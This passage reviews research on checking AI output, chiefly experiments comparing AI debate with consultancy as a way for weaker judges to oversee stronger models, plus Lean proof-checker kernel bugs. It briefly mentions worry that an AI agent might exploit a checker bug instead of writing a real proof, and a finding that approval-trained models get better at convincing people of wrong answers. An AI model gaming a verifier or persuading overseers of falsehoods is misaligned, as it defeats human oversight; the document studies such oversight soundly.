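The checking software can also contain mistakes. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to approve every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in the kernel and similar programs in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. In response, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its correctness. Mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of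 the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

Lean can also help with reasoning in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of written proofs, then trains a model on those labels to judge proofs that have no code. Lean replaces the human labellers that Lightman and colleagues used. Unlike counting successful continuations, it can also label proofs that don't end in a number. The trained model can still be wrong about a new proof because it predicts what Lean would find without running Lean.

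Most of what doctors and lawyers need to check is hard to state precisely enough for a machine to verify. Even when it can be stated that precisely, someone has to check the inputs. A program like Lean could confirm every calculation in the twelve-step dose example, but if the model had wrongly entered 250 mL as the bag size, the wrong pump rate would pass, so a nurse would still have to check the size on the label.

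## Judges reading debates between advocates

Doctors and lawyers can rarely state their arguments precisely enough for a program like Lean to check, but they can ask a second AI model to attack what the first model wrote. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training a model to win debates should teach it to be honest if lies are easier to expose than to defend.

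A typical debate experiment runs as follows:

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. Each advocate gets one answer to defend and writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. The advocates reply to each other for several rounds. In some versions the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge picks an answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, since a person usually must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

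Suppose a court clerk has to decide whether a company sued over a debt before the deadline. The law allows four years from the last payment, and the company sued in June 2024. The clerk hasn't read the file, but both advocates have, and they can quote from it. The first argues that the company sued in time and quotes an account statement showing a $50 payment in March 2021. The second quotes the next page, which shows that the bank returned that payment for lack of funds. The last payment that went through was in January 2019. The first advocate replies that the customer at least tried to pay, but a failed attempt doesn't change the date of the last payment.

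In a consultancy, the clerk would have seen only the first quotation, which is genuine. She would have discovered the returned payment only by asking whether the money had arrived, and she had no particular reason to ask. If the payment had gone through, the second advocate would have had nothing to quote.

### Early debates about texts the judge could read

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer each question. All the workers could search the story. Some also saw quotations the writers had picked, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

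On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68.0% of the time when they had only the story, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the story, quotations and arguments. The quotations seemed to help, but adding the arguments did not. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

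Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, because the writers in the first had not replied to each other. They also chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Some rebuttals were strong. When one writer argued that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, another pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Yet judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% when they saw only the story and quotations, a difference that could be due to chance.

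### Judges who could not see the evidence

Michael and colleagues used similar stories, but their judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the researchers' software had verified as genuine. The advocates and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time, so they caught the error 60% of the time.

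Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. Their other figures support the evidence comparison, but the 68% is a ratio of rounds (an average of 2.7 in debates and 4.0 in consultancies) rather than of text. Advocates in a debate together wrote about 1,320 characters per round, compared with 1,000 from a consultant, so judges had only about 11% less text to read.

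The judges' mistakes support the idea behind the court example. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending a wrong answer. In debates, the opponent could supply that evidence. The most common problem in debates, found in 46% of the mistakes, was that the advocate for the right answer did not use important evidence well.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and defended wrong answers badly, so judges rejected 87% of those answers. The comparison between human debates and consultancies also has a weakness, because the researchers began running consultancies only in June 2023, four months after the first debates, and the participants changed over that time.

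In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI advocates, again with stories the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates, 78% with consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In debates, persuasion helped the advocate for the right answer more than the advocate for the wrong one. The consultancy result fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that a model trained on people's approval becomes better at convincing them of wrong answers, since the evaluators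 in that study also heard only one side.

### Length, turns, quotations and the opponent

Khan and colleagues limited debates and consultancies to the same 900 words, giving each debater half as many words as a consultant. Debates still did better, so length does not explain their advantage. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones.

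More rounds have not clearly helped either. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. One model proposed a solution, a second criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Removing every message after the first critique made no measurable difference.

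Michael and colleagues, however, concluded that judges often stopped too early. In 25% of the debates they judged wrongly, judges had decided after a single round. The two findings are compatible, since one good reply may be enough. In those debates, each advocate wrote an opening without seeing the other's, so a judge who stopped after one round had read no rebuttal. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic had already seen the proposed solution, so its first message was a rebuttal.

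Judges who cannot see the source seem to need genuine quotations from it. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, an advocate for a wrong answer could invent a different version of the story. But quotations alone are not enough. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined, yet judges did worse with consultants because the consultant chose what to quote.

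The presence of an opponent therefore looks most important, but an opponent both argues for the other answer and attacks the first advocate's case. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these effects by also showing an AI judge two consultancies, one for each answer, that did not respond to each other.

| What the AI judge read | Easier questions | Harder questions |
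|---|---|---|
| One consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultancies | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement came from reading a case for each answer. Letting the advocates respond to each other added almost nothing on easier questions and 3.7 points on harder ones.

Adding another voice is not enough, though. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant, and judges still did worse than with debate. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Debate made these judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve wrong solutions, without making them reject many more right ones.

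In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate did not help. The judges also checked less once they had a critique to read. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved any checking fell from 67–82% in consultancies to 16–31% in debates. This judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A doctor reading a fluent critique could make the same mistake.

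### Judges who already have an opinion

Doctors and lawyers often have an opinion before they see any argument, unlike readers of an obscure story. They may therefore be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Half accepted mainstream views and half were sceptical. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o provided the arguments and cited sources.

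Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Separate accuracy figures for right and wrong consultants make it possible to calculate how often judges agreed with each.

| | Before the consultant argued | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agreed with a consultant who was right | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Judges agreed with a consultant who was wrong | 39.1% | 62.6% |
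| Discrimination | 22.8 points | 21.3 points |

The consultants raised agreement by 22 points when they were right and by almost 24 when they were wrong. Judges caught only 37% of the consultants' wrong answers.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who were highly confident at the start, 13% of those who began with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear among people with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) but not among sceptics (4.7 points, *p* = 0.2).

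*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger experiment on unfamiliar science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some early research on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Each participant answered one question before and after reading. The group sizes below were calculated from the published percentages.

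| What people read | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, followed by a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(The last column shows answers given before any discussion.)

The main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). It looks impressive partly because this group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score, 53 right answers out of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. Combining the three groups that read debates gives a more reliable estimate, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group ended about 10 points lower, but it had only 80 people, so even this gap could be due to chance.

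Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall, from 85.3% to 79.0% (*p* = 0.068). These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debates.

An AI's answer can give a judge an opinion that then biases them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 supplied an answer with reasons, and its answers were right 75% of the time. Participants then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

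After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. The list of points did not help, as participants with it scored 73% and those without it 74%. Ten people who did the same research without AI also averaged 73%, and the best two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers made anyone less accurate. But the results do show that people who look for evidence after seeing an answer can still miss its errors.

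### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Critics object that comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it is. A consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would score 50%. A good AI system trying to be right would be far more reliable. If it were right 95% of the time, a judge who always accepted its answers would score 95%, more than human judges averaged with debate in any of these experiments.

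Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case. A model trained on people's approval may learn to defend wrong answers convincingly, and researchers need many wrong answers to study the effect. Having the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time also gives judges the same starting odds as in a debate.

Whether debate or consultancy produces more right decisions depends on how often the consultant is right. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If *p* is the share of the consultant's answers that are right, judges' percentage accuracy with consultancy is 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*). When *p* is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that judges scored with debate. The same calculation for the human advocates in the study by Michael and colleagues gives about 0.86. Above those levels, consultancy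 would produce more right decisions than debate if judges behaved the same way with a more reliable consultant.

Debate could still be safer for catching errors. When the AI's own answer is wrong, a judge rejects it by picking the right side of the debate. On the COVID-19 claims, judges would reject a wrong answer 70% of the time in debate, compared with 37% in consultancy. This assumes that the judge does not know which side is the AI's own answer, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that judges will usually be so neutral. A doctor who believes that an AI system is normally right may guess which answer is the AI's and lean towards it before the debate begins.

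A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared this with open debate, in which one AI chooses its answer and another argues against it. Their AI judges accepted the chosen answer less often in open debate. They did slightly worse when that answer was right, but were less likely to accept it when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues also used open consultancy and let the critic agree with the proposed solution, so the gains in their three successful pairings did not depend on forcing a model to defend a position it would otherwise reject.

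The evidence from human judges is thinner. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each on the same kinds of subject and let them question a chatbot, GPT-3.5, whose usual answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, a format closer to two separate consultancies than to a full debate. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the chatbot alone.

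The researchers found no clear overall benefit from reading both arguments. In an analysis they had not planned, people who had read both were clearly more accurate on questions where the chatbot's usual answer was wrong (*p* < 0.001). Participants answered these questions correctly 72 times, but in 20 of those cases the chatbot happened to support the right answer when they talked to it, so they had no error to catch.

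Recchia and colleagues knew of no oversight method that had beaten open consultancy in tests with human judges and a leading AI model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is not a counterexample, because they too told the consultant which answer to defend rather than letting it choose.

### No specialist judges

None of these experiments recruited judges for their expertise in the subject. Several papers call the advocates experts only because the advocates had read the story. Recchia and colleagues had specialists check the law and surgery questions, then gave the questions to participants who mostly lacked that knowledge. Where participants had medical or legal experience, it made no clear difference.

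How much a debate helps a specialist probably depends on how much of the evidence she has already seen. Debate did not help the early judges who could read the story, and a radiologist who has the whole scan is in a similar position. An opponent was useful to the judges who saw only quotations, whose situation is closer to that of a lawyer facing thousands of unread pages. Specialists may notice some omissions without help, such as a disease that nobody mentioned, but a doctor who hasn't read page 40 of a patient's notes can't know that it records a bad reaction to the proposed drug.

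Specialists usually hold firmer opinions than lay people, which could limit the benefit of debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, only a third of confident judges who were wrong changed their minds after a debate. Carro and colleagues found slightly larger gains among people who started out less confident, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Instead of a full debate, a hospital could show doctors the AI's answer with one critique from a separate model that is free to agree with it. The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest first testing whether the critic or the doctors are better at picking out the wrong answers from the same set of AI answers. If the critic is no better than the doctors, its critique is unlikely to help them and may lead them to check less.
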